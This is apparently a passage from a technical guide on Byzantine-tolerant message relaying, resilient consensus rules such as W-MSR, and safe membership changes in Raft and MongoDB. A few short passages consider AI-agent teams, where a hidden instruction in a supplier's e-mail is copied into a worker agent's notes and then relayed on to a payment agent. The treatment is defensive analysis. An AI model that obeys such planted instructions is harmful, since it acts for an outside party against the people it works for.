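Step 2 allows messages to be stored and forwarded later. In the example, a stores p's message at time 1 and sends it to b when they meet at time 2.

Step 4 prevents forgeries. If p never sent m, every record of m from p has passed through a Byzantine agent, and step 3 ensures that the record names at least one such agent. The Byzantine agents therefore cut all these records. Since there are at most f Byzantine agents, the receiver does not accept m.

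When the cut is greater than 2f, genuine messages get through by journeys whose relays are all honest. If f agents could cut all of these journeys, then those agents and the f Byzantine ones would together cut every journey from p to q. That cut would contain at most 2f agents, which contradicts the condition. So the records that arrive by honest journeys are enough for q to accept the message.

Dolev's acceptance rule would be too strict for the five-relay network. The cut there is 3, so relaying can tolerate one Byzantine relay. The four honest relays still provide a journey through any three of them, and no single agent is on all of those journeys, so the receiver accepts the message under step 4. Under Dolev's rule, it would wait forever for two copies that took separate routes.

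The algorithm puts a heavy load on the network because agents send all their records every time something changes and the number of possible relay sets grows quickly with the number of agents. The proof assumes that links and memories have enough capacity for this.

### Why a cut of 2f is too small

In the three-relay example with f = 1, the cut is 2, so the condition for unsigned messages fails. Suppose that q receives these copies:

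| Relays named in the record | Message |
|---|---|
| a, c | m |
| a, b | m |
| a, c, b | m |
| c, b | m′ |

Either p sent m and Byzantine node c forwarded m′ to b instead, or p sent m′ and Byzantine node a replaced it with m. Since q receives the same copies in both cases, it cannot determine which message to accept. Accepting the majority message would be wrong in the second case, where three of the four copies are false.

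The general proof uses the same idea. If the cut is at most 2f, it can be split into two groups, C1 and C2, of at most f agents each. Everything that q learns about p's message passes through at least one of these agents. Now compare two runs:

- p sends m. The agents in C1 are Byzantine and behave as if p had sent m′.
- p sends m′. The agents in C2 are Byzantine and behave as if p had sent m.

In both runs, q receives the same messages, but it should accept m in the first and m′ in the second. A better algorithm would not help, because q never receives the information it needs to tell the runs apart.

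Signatures remove the ambiguity if q has p's public key and the Byzantine agents do not have p's private key. Byzantine agents can then withhold p's messages but cannot forge them, so q needs only one validly signed copy, which can reach it if at least one journey avoids the Byzantine agents. In the example, removing any one relay leaves a journey, so signed relaying works with f = 1.

But q must first obtain the right public key. Maurer and colleagues note that agents in a changing network are unlikely to hold everyone's keys from the start and may have trouble reaching an authority that can supply them. They also suggest unsigned relaying as a backup for distributing a software patch or new keys when the cryptography fails, as it did with Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL software.

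In the team of seven that pays suppliers, only the checker can send messages to the payment agent, so the cut between any worker and the payment agent is 1. If the checker may be Byzantine, both conditions fail, and the workers cannot reliably reach the payment agent even with signatures. The company chose this bottleneck to keep supplier text away from the payment agent. Adding routes around the checker would make delivery more reliable but would also give planted instructions more ways to reach the payment agent.

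### How much time relaying saves

Without relays, p can only wait until it meets q. Maurer and colleagues compared waiting with relaying in three settings, each with ten agents. The figures below are for f = 1.

The first setting used recorded contacts between people carrying small wireless devices at the Infocom 2005 conference. It covered the ten participants with the most contacts during eight hours of the second day, and each message had ten minutes to arrive. For messages sent at 9:15, 60% of pairs met directly in time. Relaying would have worked for 80% of pairs without signatures and for all pairs with them.

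In the second, robots moved at random on a 10 × 10 grid and could communicate only when they were in the same place. Over more than 10,000 simulations, relaying reduced the average time to communicate by 38% without signatures and by 51% with them. The gain shrinks as f rises. At f = 4, the unsigned condition requires a cut greater than 8, but there are only eight possible relays, so p and q have to be in the same place to communicate.

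The third used the real timetable of the Paris subway to simulate people travelling on it at random. They could communicate when they were at the same station or when their trains passed each other. Here the reductions were 36% and 49%.

These results show how often contacts satisfy the two conditions, but they do not come from a deployed system under attack. The 9:15 figure describes one moment among very sociable participants. Random movement also brings many different pairs together. An organisation would gain much less if all contact between two of its departments went through one agent.

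### Checking whether a network meets the condition

Standard algorithms quickly find the smallest cut in a fixed graph. For journeys, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large inputs, and most researchers believe none exists.

Zschoche, Fluschnik and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Complexity of Finding Small Separators in Temporal Graphs* that finding a small separator is NP-complete with just two time steps if messages can cross several edges in one step. If messages can cross only one edge per step, the problem can be solved quickly for up to four steps and becomes NP-complete at five.

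Their proof for two steps starts from a known hard problem, vertex cover: given a graph, find the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. They turn the graph into a changing network between a sender s and a receiver z:

- Each vertex v becomes a group of three relays, s_v, v and z_v. The edges between them and to s and z appear at times that leave two efficient ways to cut the group. An attacker can remove v alone or remove both s_v and z_v.
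- Each edge between two vertices v and w adds the journeys s → s_v → z_w → z and s → s_w → z_v → z. If the attacker chooses the cheap option for both v and w, these journeys survive.

The attacker therefore has to use the option that takes one extra relay for at least one end of every edge. The vertices where it does so form a vertex cover. With n vertices, the smallest cut has n relays plus one for each vertex in the smallest cover, so anyone who could find that cut quickly could also solve vertex cover quickly.

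The difficulty hardly matters for small systems. To check the unsigned condition for one pair, a program can try every set of 2f relays and test whether a journey remains without them. That means ten sets per pair in a team of seven with f = 1, but about a billion with 100 agents and f = 3. Zschoche and colleagues also prove that the problem stays hard, in a technical sense, even when the cut is small, so there is probably no method that avoids this kind of growth.

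The problem gets easier if only a few agents have changing edges and messages can cross several edges in one step. If a message can cross only one edge per step, the problem can be hard even if the edges never change, because limiting the number of steps also limits the length of a path.

### All pairs and all starting times

Maurer and colleagues' condition applies to a single message with a given sender, receiver and starting time. In the three-relay network, a message that p sends at time 2 can travel only along p → c → b → q, so the cut is 1. Even signed relaying then fails with f = 1, although it works for a message sent at time 1.

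*On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2026) extends the condition to every pair and every starting time. Its model allows one edge per step. The table gives the paper's conditions for unsigned messages.

| What should work | Condition |
|---|---|
| One message from p to q, sent at time t | The cut from p to q is greater than 2f, counting only journeys that start at t or later |
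| A message between any pair, sent at time t | The same, for every pair |
| A message between any pair, sent at any time | The same, for every pair and every t |
| Any of these, with lossy links or slow agents | The cut must exceed 2f for every t, for the pair or pairs concerned |

With signatures, f replaces 2f throughout.

The last row covers links that may lose a message any finite number of times and agents that may take an unknown but finite time to process it. Good sets of journeys must then keep recurring, because messages sent along any one set may be lost or late. Agents must also send their stores at every step, because earlier attempts may have failed.

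Checking these conditions exactly is still NP-complete, so Bonomi and colleagues identify two kinds of network that satisfy them and are easier to check.

In the first case, every edge reappears infinitely often, and the graph of these edges is (2f + 1)-connected. The order in which edges appear then no longer matters, so Menger's theorem applies again and Dolev's condition is sufficient.

Bonomi and colleagues also prove a converse, that any network satisfying the condition for all pairs and all starting times contains a (2f + 1)-connected network of recurring edges. A fixed set of agents has only finitely many possible edges, so after some time, every edge that appears only finitely often has disappeared permanently. The condition must still hold with the edges that remain. The timing problem therefore reduces to Dolev's fixed-graph condition over an unlimited run, but not over a limited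 period or with a deadline.

In the second kind of network, every snapshot is (2f + 1)-connected. If links are reliable and agents respond promptly, this also guarantees that every message arrives within n − 2f − 1 steps. Without any 2f of the agents, the other n − 2f are still connected at every step, so at least one more of them receives the message each time until all have it. In a group of seven with f = 1, this takes at most four steps. But each agent needs at least three neighbours at all times, so the group needs at least 11 links.

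### Unknown schedules, new members and harmful messages

All these conditions concern future edges. A designer may know them in advance, for instance if robots follow a fixed timetable. Otherwise, the designer has to assume that contacts will keep recurring, which cannot be proved from a log of past contacts.

If this assumption is wrong, messages may never arrive, but q still does not accept a forged one. This guarantee depends only on the number of Byzantine agents and on agents knowing which neighbour sent them each record. Receivers can therefore use the algorithm without knowing how the network will change, if they can tolerate waiting indefinitely.

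The assumption that the set of agents is fixed is harder to relax. The algorithms of Maurer and colleagues and of Bonomi and colleagues both rely on it, and both need a known value of f. Bonomi and colleagues defer open systems to future work.

When an agent leaves, journeys that depend on stored messages can be lost. If a leaves the three-relay network after time 1, the journey p → a → b → q is no longer possible. All remaining journeys pass through c, so the cut falls from 2 to 1 and signed relaying no longer tolerates a Byzantine agent.

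New members can also undermine the protection against forgeries. With f = 1, an attacker that joins under two names and has edges to q can send q the same forged message under both names. The two records have no relay in common, so q accepts the message. Signatures prevent this forgery, but they do not stop false identities from occupying all the journeys and blocking messages.

To be reliable, relays must also pass on the exact message. An agent built on a language model may send a summary instead. Two honest relays would then word the message differently, so the acceptance rule would treat their versions as different messages, and the sender's signature would match neither.

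Even a perfectly relayed message may be false or harmful. If W4 copies a hidden instruction from a supplier's e-mail into its notes, reliable relaying delivers the instruction intact and under W4's name. A signature shows that W4 sent the notes, but not that the instruction came from someone authorized to give it. If W4 is Byzantine, it can send different notes to different colleagues, each of whom can correctly verify that their version came from W4.

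## Reaching agreement when neighbours change

Robots choosing a meeting point or sensors estimating a temperature only need to end up with nearly the same value, and they can do so without every message arriving intact. A common method is repeated averaging, in which each agent keeps replacing its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. Without attackers, this works in a changing network if the links that appear within each interval of limited length together connect all the agents.

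Liao, Shi and colleagues note in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) that a single malicious agent can pull all the others to its own value by never changing it. Reliable relaying under Dolev's condition would prevent this, but it needs routes across the whole network and a lot of computation. The methods below use only the information an agent receives from its neighbours.

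### Dropping the extremes

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). At each step, every honest agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' current values.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
3. Of the values below its own, it drops the f lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
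4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain. The weights add up to 1, and none is smaller than a fixed positive number α.

Suppose that f = 1 and an agent with value 5 has neighbours with values 1, 4, 6 and 100. It drops 1 and 100, then averages 4, 5 and 6 with equal weights to get 5. If its only neighbours have values 4 and 100, it drops both and its value stops changing. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that agents with too few neighbours can get stuck like this even if no agent is malicious.

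LeBlanc and colleagues require the honest agents' values to converge to a common number and always stay within the range of those agents' initial values.

The second requirement does not depend on the shape of the graph. If a value above every honest one remains after step 2, the agent must have dropped f others at least as high, so at least f + 1 of its neighbours are misbehaving. If no agent ever has more than f misbehaving neighbours, honest values stay in the range however the links change. Attackers can still influence where in the range the agents end up. The rule also needs values that an agent can sort, such as prices or positions, so it does not apply directly to text.

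### Why connectivity is not enough

Suppose a network has two groups of four agents, and each agent is linked to every other agent in its own group and to one partner in the other group. This network has a connectivity of four, so it easily meets Dolev's condition for f = 1.

Suppose one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, with f = 1 and no malicious agents. Each agent receives three values equal to its own and one different value, from its partner. It drops the different value, so no agent ever changes its value. Larger groups increase the connectivity, but the groups still never agree because each agent has only one neighbour outside its own group.

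LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different property, which they call robustness:

- A set of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has at least r neighbours outside the set.
- A graph is r-robust if, for every two non-empty sets with no agent in common, at least one set is r-reachable.
- A graph is (r, s)-robust if, for every two such sets, all members of one set have at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s agents in the two sets together have r neighbours outside their own set.

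In the example, neither group is 2-reachable, so the graph is not 2-robust.

A graph that is (2f + 1)-robust prevents such deadlocks. If the honest agents with the highest values form one set and those with the lowest form another, at least one of these sets contains an agent with 2f + 1 neighbours outside that set. At most f of these neighbours misbehave, so at least f + 1 are honest and have less extreme values. The agent can drop at most f of those values, so at least one remains to move its own value towards the middle.

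### Conditions for a fixed graph

The exact condition depends on how many agents misbehave and what they can do. LeBlanc and colleagues call an agent "malicious" if it can choose any value but, unlike a Byzantine agent, must send the same value to all its neighbours. This definition suits radio broadcasts and robots that observe one another's positions.

The bound f may apply to the whole network (the f-total model) or to the neighbours of each honest agent (the f-local model). The local model allows many more attackers if they are spread out. The table shows what W-MSR requires.

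| Attackers | Condition on the fixed graph | Status |
|---|---|---|
| f malicious in total | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| f malicious among each agent's neighbours | (f + 1)-robust | Necessary |
| f malicious among each agent's neighbours | (2f + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
| f Byzantine, in total or among each agent's neighbours | (2f + 1)-robust | Sufficient |

*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) explains why the condition in the first row is necessary. If it fails, there are two sets of agents in which at most f agents in total have at least f + 1 neighbours outside their own set, and each set also contains other agents. The attacker takes over these f or fewer agents and keeps their values fixed. Suppose one set starts at 0, the other at 1 and everyone else in between. Each honest agent in the two sets has at most f neighbours outside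 its own set and drops all their values, so the sets never agree.

The two kinds of robustness require different numbers of agents. A graph of n agents can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust (Dibaji and Ishii, 2017, *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks*). Being (2f + 1)-robust therefore takes at least 4f + 1 agents, while 2f + 1 can be enough for the condition in the first row. A group of seven can tolerate three malicious agents in total if all its members are linked, but is guaranteed to tolerate only one under the local model.

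The network can tolerate three attackers out of seven agents, while the classical bound f < n/3 allows only two, because an attacker must send the same value to all its neighbours. Suppose honest agents a and b have the values 0 and 1 and are linked to each other and to an attacker c, with f = 1. If c is Byzantine, it can send 0 to a and 1 to b. Each honest agent then drops the other's value, and neither moves. If c has to send both the same value, at least one of them always moves towards the other.

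This triangle is 2-robust and even (2, 2)-robust, so it contradicts Liao and colleagues' claims that (f + 1)-robustness is enough under the f-local Byzantine model and that (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness is enough under the f-total one. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) states that (2f + 1)-robustness is sufficient against f-local Byzantine agents and that some 2f-robust networks fail.

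### Graphs that are robust only over time

A moving group of robots may never form a robust graph at any single moment. There are three ways to relax the requirement.

The simplest approach is to require the graph to be robust only some of the time. W-MSR still works under the f-local malicious model if the graph is (2f + 1)-robust at least once in every time window of some fixed length.

The second is to give agents a memory. Saldaña, Prorok and colleagues, in *Resilient Consensus for Time-Varying Networks of Dynamic Agents*, propose SW-MSR, a sliding-window version of W-MSR. Each agent keeps the latest value from every neighbour it has now or had during the last T steps, and applies the W-MSR rule to all of these values. A changing graph is (T, r)-robust if, at every step t ≥ T, the union of its snapshots from t − T to t is r-robust. Saldaña and colleagues prove that (T, 2f + 1)-robustness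 is sufficient for agreement.

The third is joint robustness, which needs no memory. *Joint Robustness of Time-Varying Networks and Its Applications to Resilient Consensus*, by Wen, Lv and colleagues, applies it to changing networks. Liao and colleagues define a set as jointly r-reachable if there is a sequence of consecutive time intervals, none longer than a fixed limit, each containing a step at which some member has r neighbours outside the set. These r neighbours must all be present at the same step. A graph is jointly r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty sets with no agent in common, at least one set is jointly r-reachable.

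| Rule | Attackers | Condition on the changing graph | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-MSR | f-local malicious | A (2f + 1)-robust snapshot recurs, with limited gaps | Sufficient |
| SW-MSR | At most f among all neighbours in the window | (T, 2f + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
| W-MSR | f-local malicious | Jointly (f + 1)-robust | Necessary, according to Liao and colleagues |
| W-MSR | f-local malicious | Jointly (2f + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
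| W-MSR | f-total malicious | Jointly (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | Sufficient |

Agents can reach agreement without the fixed limit on the intervals. For example, five fully linked agents that meet only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on go through the same values as in a fixed graph, but later.

The condition in the last row comes from Liao and colleagues' table, which disagrees with their text. In the text, they write that joint (2f + 1)-robustness is both necessary and sufficient. It cannot be necessary, because a fixed graph is a special case of a changing one, and Dibaji and Ishii give a fixed graph of five agents that is (2, 2)-robust but not 3-robust. The conference paper that introduced joint (r, s)-robustness is titled *Sufficient and Necessary Condition for Resilient Consensus under Time-varying Topologies*, which suggests that its condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

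For example, five agents can form the ring 1–2–3–4–5–1 at odd steps and the ring 1–3–5–2–4–1 at even steps. The second ring consists of exactly the links missing from the first.

Neither ring is 2-robust. In the first, for example, each member of {1, 2} and each member of {3, 4} has only one neighbour outside its own set. But two agents that are neighbours in one ring are not neighbours in the other, so each has two neighbours outside the pair there. Of any two disjoint sets, at least one has no more than two members, so every member of that set has two outside neighbours at some step in each round of two steps. The sequence is therefore jointly (2, 2)-robust, which is sufficient against one malicious agent in total.

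Let agent 5 be malicious and always send 100, and let the others use W-MSR with f = 1 and equal weights.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After step 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After step 3 | 1.625 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 continues towards 2, so all honest agents agree. If the first ring never changed, agent 1 would approach 1 and the others would stay at 1, 2 and 3. If the second ring never changed, the agents would likewise fail to agree for other starting values.

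No agent in this sequence ever has three neighbours at once, so the sequence is not jointly 3-robust and plain W-MSR has no guarantee under the f-local model. But the two rings together contain all ten possible links, so the sequence is (1, 3)-robust and SW-MSR with T = 1 works.

Memory can also make the difference between agreement and no movement at all. Suppose that the five agents meet in pairs, two pairs at a time, so that everyone has met everyone else after five steps. With f = 1, plain W-MSR drops the only value that an agent hears, and nobody ever moves. SW-MSR with T = 4 succeeds, because its window always covers all ten links. (Liao and colleagues state the theorem about (T, 2f + 1)-robustness for plain W-MSR, which this example rules out.)

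Merging snapshots is safe here, unlike in the analysis of relayed messages, because agents remember what they heard over each link and the condition must hold for every window.

The honest agents are guaranteed to agree eventually, but not quickly. In the proof by Saldaña and colleagues, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values, measured over the whole window, shrinks by at least a fraction α^(h(T + 1) + T)/2 every h(T + 1) + T steps, where h is the number of honest agents. With six honest agents, T = 2 and α = 0.1, that fraction is 5 × 10⁻²¹ every 20 steps. Agreement may come far sooner, but a designer with a deadline cannot rely on this bound.

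### New links and moving attackers

More links can make a graph more robust, but they can also add attackers to an agent's neighbourhood. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore require the f-local bound to hold at every step. One violation can do lasting damage. Suppose f = 1 and an honest agent with value 5 hears 4, 6 and a malicious 100. It drops 4 and 100 and moves to 5.5. If a new link also brings it a malicious 90, it still drops only 4 and 100, and its value jumps to about 34. The agent now holds a value outside the safe range and passes it on, even if the new link then disappears.

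Memory makes the bound harder to meet. The proof for SW-MSR allows at most f misbehaving agents among all the neighbours an agent has had during the window. An agent that meets one attacker at step 1 and another at step 3 may have two in its window, even though it never has two at once. A longer window therefore includes more useful links but also more attackers. If every agent meets everyone within the window, as in the pairwise schedule, the local bound allows no more attackers than a bound on the total, which has the advantage that new links cannot violate it.

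Attackers may also move from agent to agent. Wang, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents*, assume that at most f agents are malicious at any moment, but the attacker can keep choosing new ones. An agent the attacker leaves becomes honest again, but its memory may still hold a corrupted value. The network can then contain more than f abnormal values at once, so (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness is no longer enough for the usual rule.

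W-MSR never drops an agent's own value, which is a problem when the agent is recovering. If a recovering agent holds 100 and its neighbours hold 4, 5 and 6, then with f = 1 it drops the 4 and moves to 37. Wang and colleagues make agents treat their own values like everyone else's, so the agent can drop the 100. Agents then have to discard more values in total, so they need more links.

How many more depends on when the attacker can move and whether a recovering agent knows that it was attacked. An agent that knows can ignore its stored value and start again from its neighbours' values. In one case, Wang and colleagues relax the condition on the network by letting recovering agents wait longer before they rejoin. Their results assume fixed graphs and attackers that must send the same value to every recipient, so they do not cover mobile Byzantine agents or a mobile attacker combined with changing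 links.

### Counting neighbours instead

Testing whether a graph is r-robust is NP-hard. A direct check compares every pair of sets with no agent in common. There are 966 such pairs for seven agents and about 100 trillion for 30. Robots that move constantly would have to repeat this check, and attackers can falsify the reports about distant links that it relies on.

*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) replaces the check with a count of each agent's neighbours. If there are at most f malicious agents in total and every honest agent always has at least f + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, W-MSR leads to agreement. When all agents have that many neighbours, the graph is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust. This is because the smaller of any two sets with no agent in common has at most ⌊n/2⌋ members, so each member has at most ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 neighbours inside the set and at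 least f + 1 outside. Lee and Panagou extend the result to the case where only the honest agents meet the requirement.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example of the two rings, each agent would need three neighbours and has only two, yet the agents agree. The condition also becomes demanding in large groups. In a group of seven with f = 1, each honest agent needs four neighbours. With 100 agents and f = 3, each needs 53 at all times.

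Lee and Panagou use the count in a controller that keeps each robot close enough to its neighbours while avoiding collisions. They tested the controller in simulations. They assume that malicious robots send false messages but move like the others. A Sybil attack can also make a robot seem to have enough neighbours when it does not.

### Following a leader

Sometimes agents should adopt a value set by designated leaders, which may lie outside the range of the followers' initial values. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) shows that ordinary robustness does not guarantee this, because an arbitrary choice of f + 1 leaders in a (2f + 1)-robust network can fail. If at most f followers are in contact with all the leaders, and all of those followers are malicious, they can stop the others from ever reaching the leaders' value.

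A graph is strongly r-robust with respect to the leaders if every non-empty set of followers is r-reachable. Usevitch and Panagou (2019), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs*, extend this to changing graphs. Followers using SW-MSR converge to a constant leader value if the union of snapshots in every window is strongly (2f + 1)-robust. This condition is sufficient even if some leaders misbehave, within the f-local bound. Relays can help when there are too few direct links. *Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for agents that also use values relayed over several links, and an example network that reaches the required level of robustness with three hops but not with one.

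Strong robustness is also much easier to test. The test marks the leaders as active, then repeatedly activates every follower with at least r active neighbours. For r ≥ 2, the graph is strongly r-robust exactly when all followers end up active.

*Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) builds this test into the algorithm and drops the requirement that the whole network be robust. At each step, agents run the activation process with r = 2f + 1. Active followers exchange values and apply W-MSR, while inactive followers keep their values and send nothing. For any sequence of graphs with f-local attackers, every honest follower that is active infinitely often converges to the leaders' value once that value stops changing. Honest followers that are active only finitely often stay within the range of honest values when the leaders' value became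 constant.

For example, with f = 1, follower a, linked to three leaders, becomes active first, and follower b, linked to a and two leaders, becomes active next. Follower c, linked only to a and b, stays inactive. If these links keep recurring, a and b converge to the leaders' value while c keeps its old one.

Attackers can affect who benefits by lying about whether they are active. If agent a is malicious and claims to be inactive, agent b counts only two active neighbours and stays inactive. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular follower will converge. At each step, the activation process also takes as many rounds of messages as there are followers.

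### When agents join and leave

All these theorems assume a fixed set of agents. Julien Hendrickx and others study averaging in open multi-agent systems, where agents keep arriving and leaving. Adding malicious agents to such a system raises problems that the results above do not solve.

An agent's departure can make the robustness condition impossible to meet. Five fully linked agents are 3-robust, the level that guarantees agreement under the f-local model with f = 1. Four agents can be at most 2-robust, however many links they have.

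Memory also causes a problem when one malicious agent leaves and another takes its place. With SW-MSR, the same window can contain values from both, so an agent may have to cope with two attackers although only one was present at any time. Deleting a departed agent's value at once would avoid this, but it would also remove links that the union needs to be robust.

The goal also has to change, because the safe range depends on the honest agents' initial values and a newcomer brings a new one. If everyone has agreed on 5 and two honest agents arrive with the value 50, an agent that uses W-MSR with f = 1 and hears from both will drop one 50 and average in the other. It would do the same if both newcomers were false identities of one attacker. If newcomers keep arriving, the honest values may never converge.

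Once membership stops changing, the fixed-set theorems apply again, with the honest agents' current values as the starting range. But if attackers exceeded the theorems' bound earlier, that range may already include values the attackers introduced. Systems whose membership keeps changing still lack a theorem bounding how far apart honest values can drift, given the arrival and departure rates, the values newcomers may bring and how many of them are malicious.

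## Replacing the members of a group that votes or shares keys

A group that decides by vote needs an agreed list of voters, called its configuration. A quorum is a set of members large enough to decide for the whole group. If members can crash but never lie, any majority can serve as a quorum. Any two majorities of the same list share at least one member, who took part in the first decision and can prevent a second one that contradicts it.

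A majority of a group's old member list and a majority of its new one may have no members in common. Suppose the group {1, 2, 3} becomes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} in one step, and servers 1 and 2 have not yet received the new list. They are a majority of the old list, while {3, 4, 5} is a majority of the new one. The two majorities can then elect separate leaders, as a contributor explains in *Is "one-phase commit" Joint Consensus still correct?*, a discussion among developers of the Raft protocol.

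Changing the membership list needs at least as much protection as any other group decision, because an attacker who can rewrite the list can choose the voters.

### Making old and new quorums overlap

Raft, published in 2014, keeps identical copies of a log on several servers. It divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The leader adds entries to the log and copies them to the other servers. An entry is committed once a majority has stored it in the leader's term, and after that it should never disappear.

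The original Raft paper changes the list by joint consensus, which has two phases:

1. The leader adds an entry that contains both lists. Servers that have stored this entry require a majority of each list for every decision, including elections.
2. Once majorities of both lists have stored it, the leader adds an entry with the new list alone. The change is complete when a majority of the new list has stored that entry.

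In the example, {3, 4, 5} cannot decide anything during the first phase, because it contains only one of the three old servers. Servers 1 and 2 can still elect a leader under the old list until two old servers have stored the joint entry. At least one of those two must be server 1 or 2, and a server that has stored the entry will not vote for a candidate that lacks it. Jepsen, a project that tests databases for consistency errors, describes the same two phases in the database RethinkDB.

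The alternative is to add or remove one server at a time. A majority of n servers has at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 members, so the sizes of a majority of n and a majority of n + 1 add up to at least n + 2. There are only n + 1 servers, so at least one belongs to both majorities. Going from three servers to five takes two such changes.

Both methods need a majority of the old list. If two of three servers have failed permanently, the third cannot replace them. An operator can impose a new list by hand, but must then ensure that the two missing servers never come back and vote under the old one.

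### The flaw in Raft's one-server method

Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's designers, described a method in his thesis for changing a group's members one server at a time. A leader could add a new member list to its log if the previous list was committed and the two differed by at most one server. Each server used the latest list in its own log, committed or not. In 2015 Ongaro announced that the method had a serious flaw, which Huanchen Zhang had found by hand while working on a class project.

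The smallest counterexample has four servers, with server 1 as leader in term 1. The list is C = {1, 2, 3, 4}.

| Step | What happens | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server 1 adds D = {1, 2, 3} to its own log and goes offline | D differs from C by one server |
| 2 | Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2 as leader in term 2 | They are a majority of C |
| 3 | Server 2 adds E = {1, 2, 4}, copies it to server 4 and treats it as committed | E differs from C by one server, and {2, 4} is a majority of E |
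| 4 | Server 1 comes back, and servers 1 and 3 elect it as leader in term 3 | Server 1 uses D, {1, 3} is a majority of D, and server 3 has never seen E |
| 5 | Server 1 overwrites E with D in the other logs | Followers adopt their leader's log |

A committed decision has disappeared. The group could also split permanently, with {1, 3} and {2, 4} each deciding on its own.

The flaw also appears when one leader adds a server and another removes one, or when they add two different servers. *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) traces all three cases to the same cause. D and E each overlap with their parent C, but not necessarily with each other.

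This can happen only if the group starts with an even number of servers, different changes compete and the leader loses its position. If two leaders each add a different server to a group of four, there are six servers in total and each new majority needs only three, so the two majorities may not overlap. If the group starts with five, there are seven servers in total and each new majority needs four, so the majorities must overlap. Joint consensus avoids this flaw because two competing joint entries both require a majority of the old list.

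Ongaro's correction requires a new leader to commit an entry from its own term before it adds a new list. In the example, server 2 would first have to store an entry on three of the four servers in C, which would be servers 2, 3 and 4 because server 1 is offline. At step 4, server 3 would then have a more recent log than server 1 and would not vote for it. Many Raft leaders already add an empty entry when they are elected, so the correction only makes them wait until that entry is committed. Ongaro gave an informal argument for the correction and said that no formal safety proof of either method existed yet.

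### MongoDB's protocol and its proof

The database MongoDB uses a replication protocol derived from Raft but changes members differently. Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol*, describe a configuration as a triple (m, v, t), where m is the list of members, v a version number and t the term. Each server stores one configuration, separately from the log, and replaces it when it receives a newer one. The configuration with the later term is newer, or the one with the higher version number if the terms are equal.

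Keeping configurations out of the log makes it easier to remove a server that has fallen behind. The leader must still meet four conditions before it installs a new list, according to *Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2021):

- Every quorum of the new list overlaps with every quorum of the current one.
- A quorum of the current list already has the current configuration (rule Q1).
- A quorum of the current list has reached the leader's term (Q2).
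- A quorum of the current list has stored every log entry committed so far (P1).

A server also refuses to vote for a candidate whose configuration is older than its own, and a new leader relabels its configuration with its new term.

These rules prevent the failure in Raft's method. When server 2 wins the election in term 2, it relabels C and must get the relabelled version to three of the four servers before it can install E. Server 1 then returns with D, which has a higher version number but an earlier term. Servers 2 and 3 refuse to vote for server 1, so no leader can be elected under D.

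P1 prevents a different problem, in which a new majority lacks a committed entry. Suppose the group {1, 2, 3} commits an entry on servers 1 and 2, then adds server 4 and later server 5. Each membership list overlaps with the one before it, but {3, 4, 5} is now a majority without the entry. P1 requires the leader to copy the entry to one more server before adding server 5, so that every majority of the five includes a server that has it.

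Schultz and colleagues used a program that checks each step of a proof to prove two safety properties. Every leader has all entries committed in earlier terms, and no two servers ever commit different entries at the same position in the log. The proof uses an invariant with 20 parts. The protocol has eight kinds of step, and each must preserve all 20 parts, which gives 160 claims to prove.

Finding the invariant took one to two months, and the proof took about four more. To save effort, Schultz and colleagues first had a program search small versions of the system for steps that broke a candidate invariant. They found no errors in the final invariant while proving it. The proof has 3,189 lines, and a laptop checks it in about 38 minutes.

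This was reportedly the first machine-checked safety proof of a Raft-based protocol for changing a group's members. It covers an abstract description of the protocol, so the code that MongoDB runs could still contain errors. It does not show that a membership change ever finishes, and it assumes that servers may stop or fall behind but never send false information.

### Quorums with Byzantine members

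If up to f members of a group are Byzantine, they can all vote for two conflicting decisions, so any two quorums must share at least f + 1 members to guarantee an honest one in common. A group of n members therefore needs quorums of ⌊(n + f)/2⌋ + 1, which is five when n = 7 and f = 2.

Adding or removing one member still works if f stays the same. The sizes of a quorum from the n-member list and a quorum from the (n + 1)-member list add up to n + f + 2. The two lists have only n + 1 distinct members in total, so the quorums share at least f + 1 members.

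Replacing a member in a single step is unsafe. In a group of seven with f = 2, the old and new lists together contain eight members, so a quorum of five from each may share only two members, and both could be Byzantine. If the group first adds the new member and then removes the old one, it needs six votes while it has eight members. Quorums before and after each change then share at least three members.

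MongoDB's protocol also relies on the leader to check that its rules are met. A Byzantine leader could skip the checks or send servers different lists with the same term and version. A protocol that tolerates Byzantine leaders can require a quorum of current members to sign each new list and every member to verify the signatures.

### Old keys and false histories

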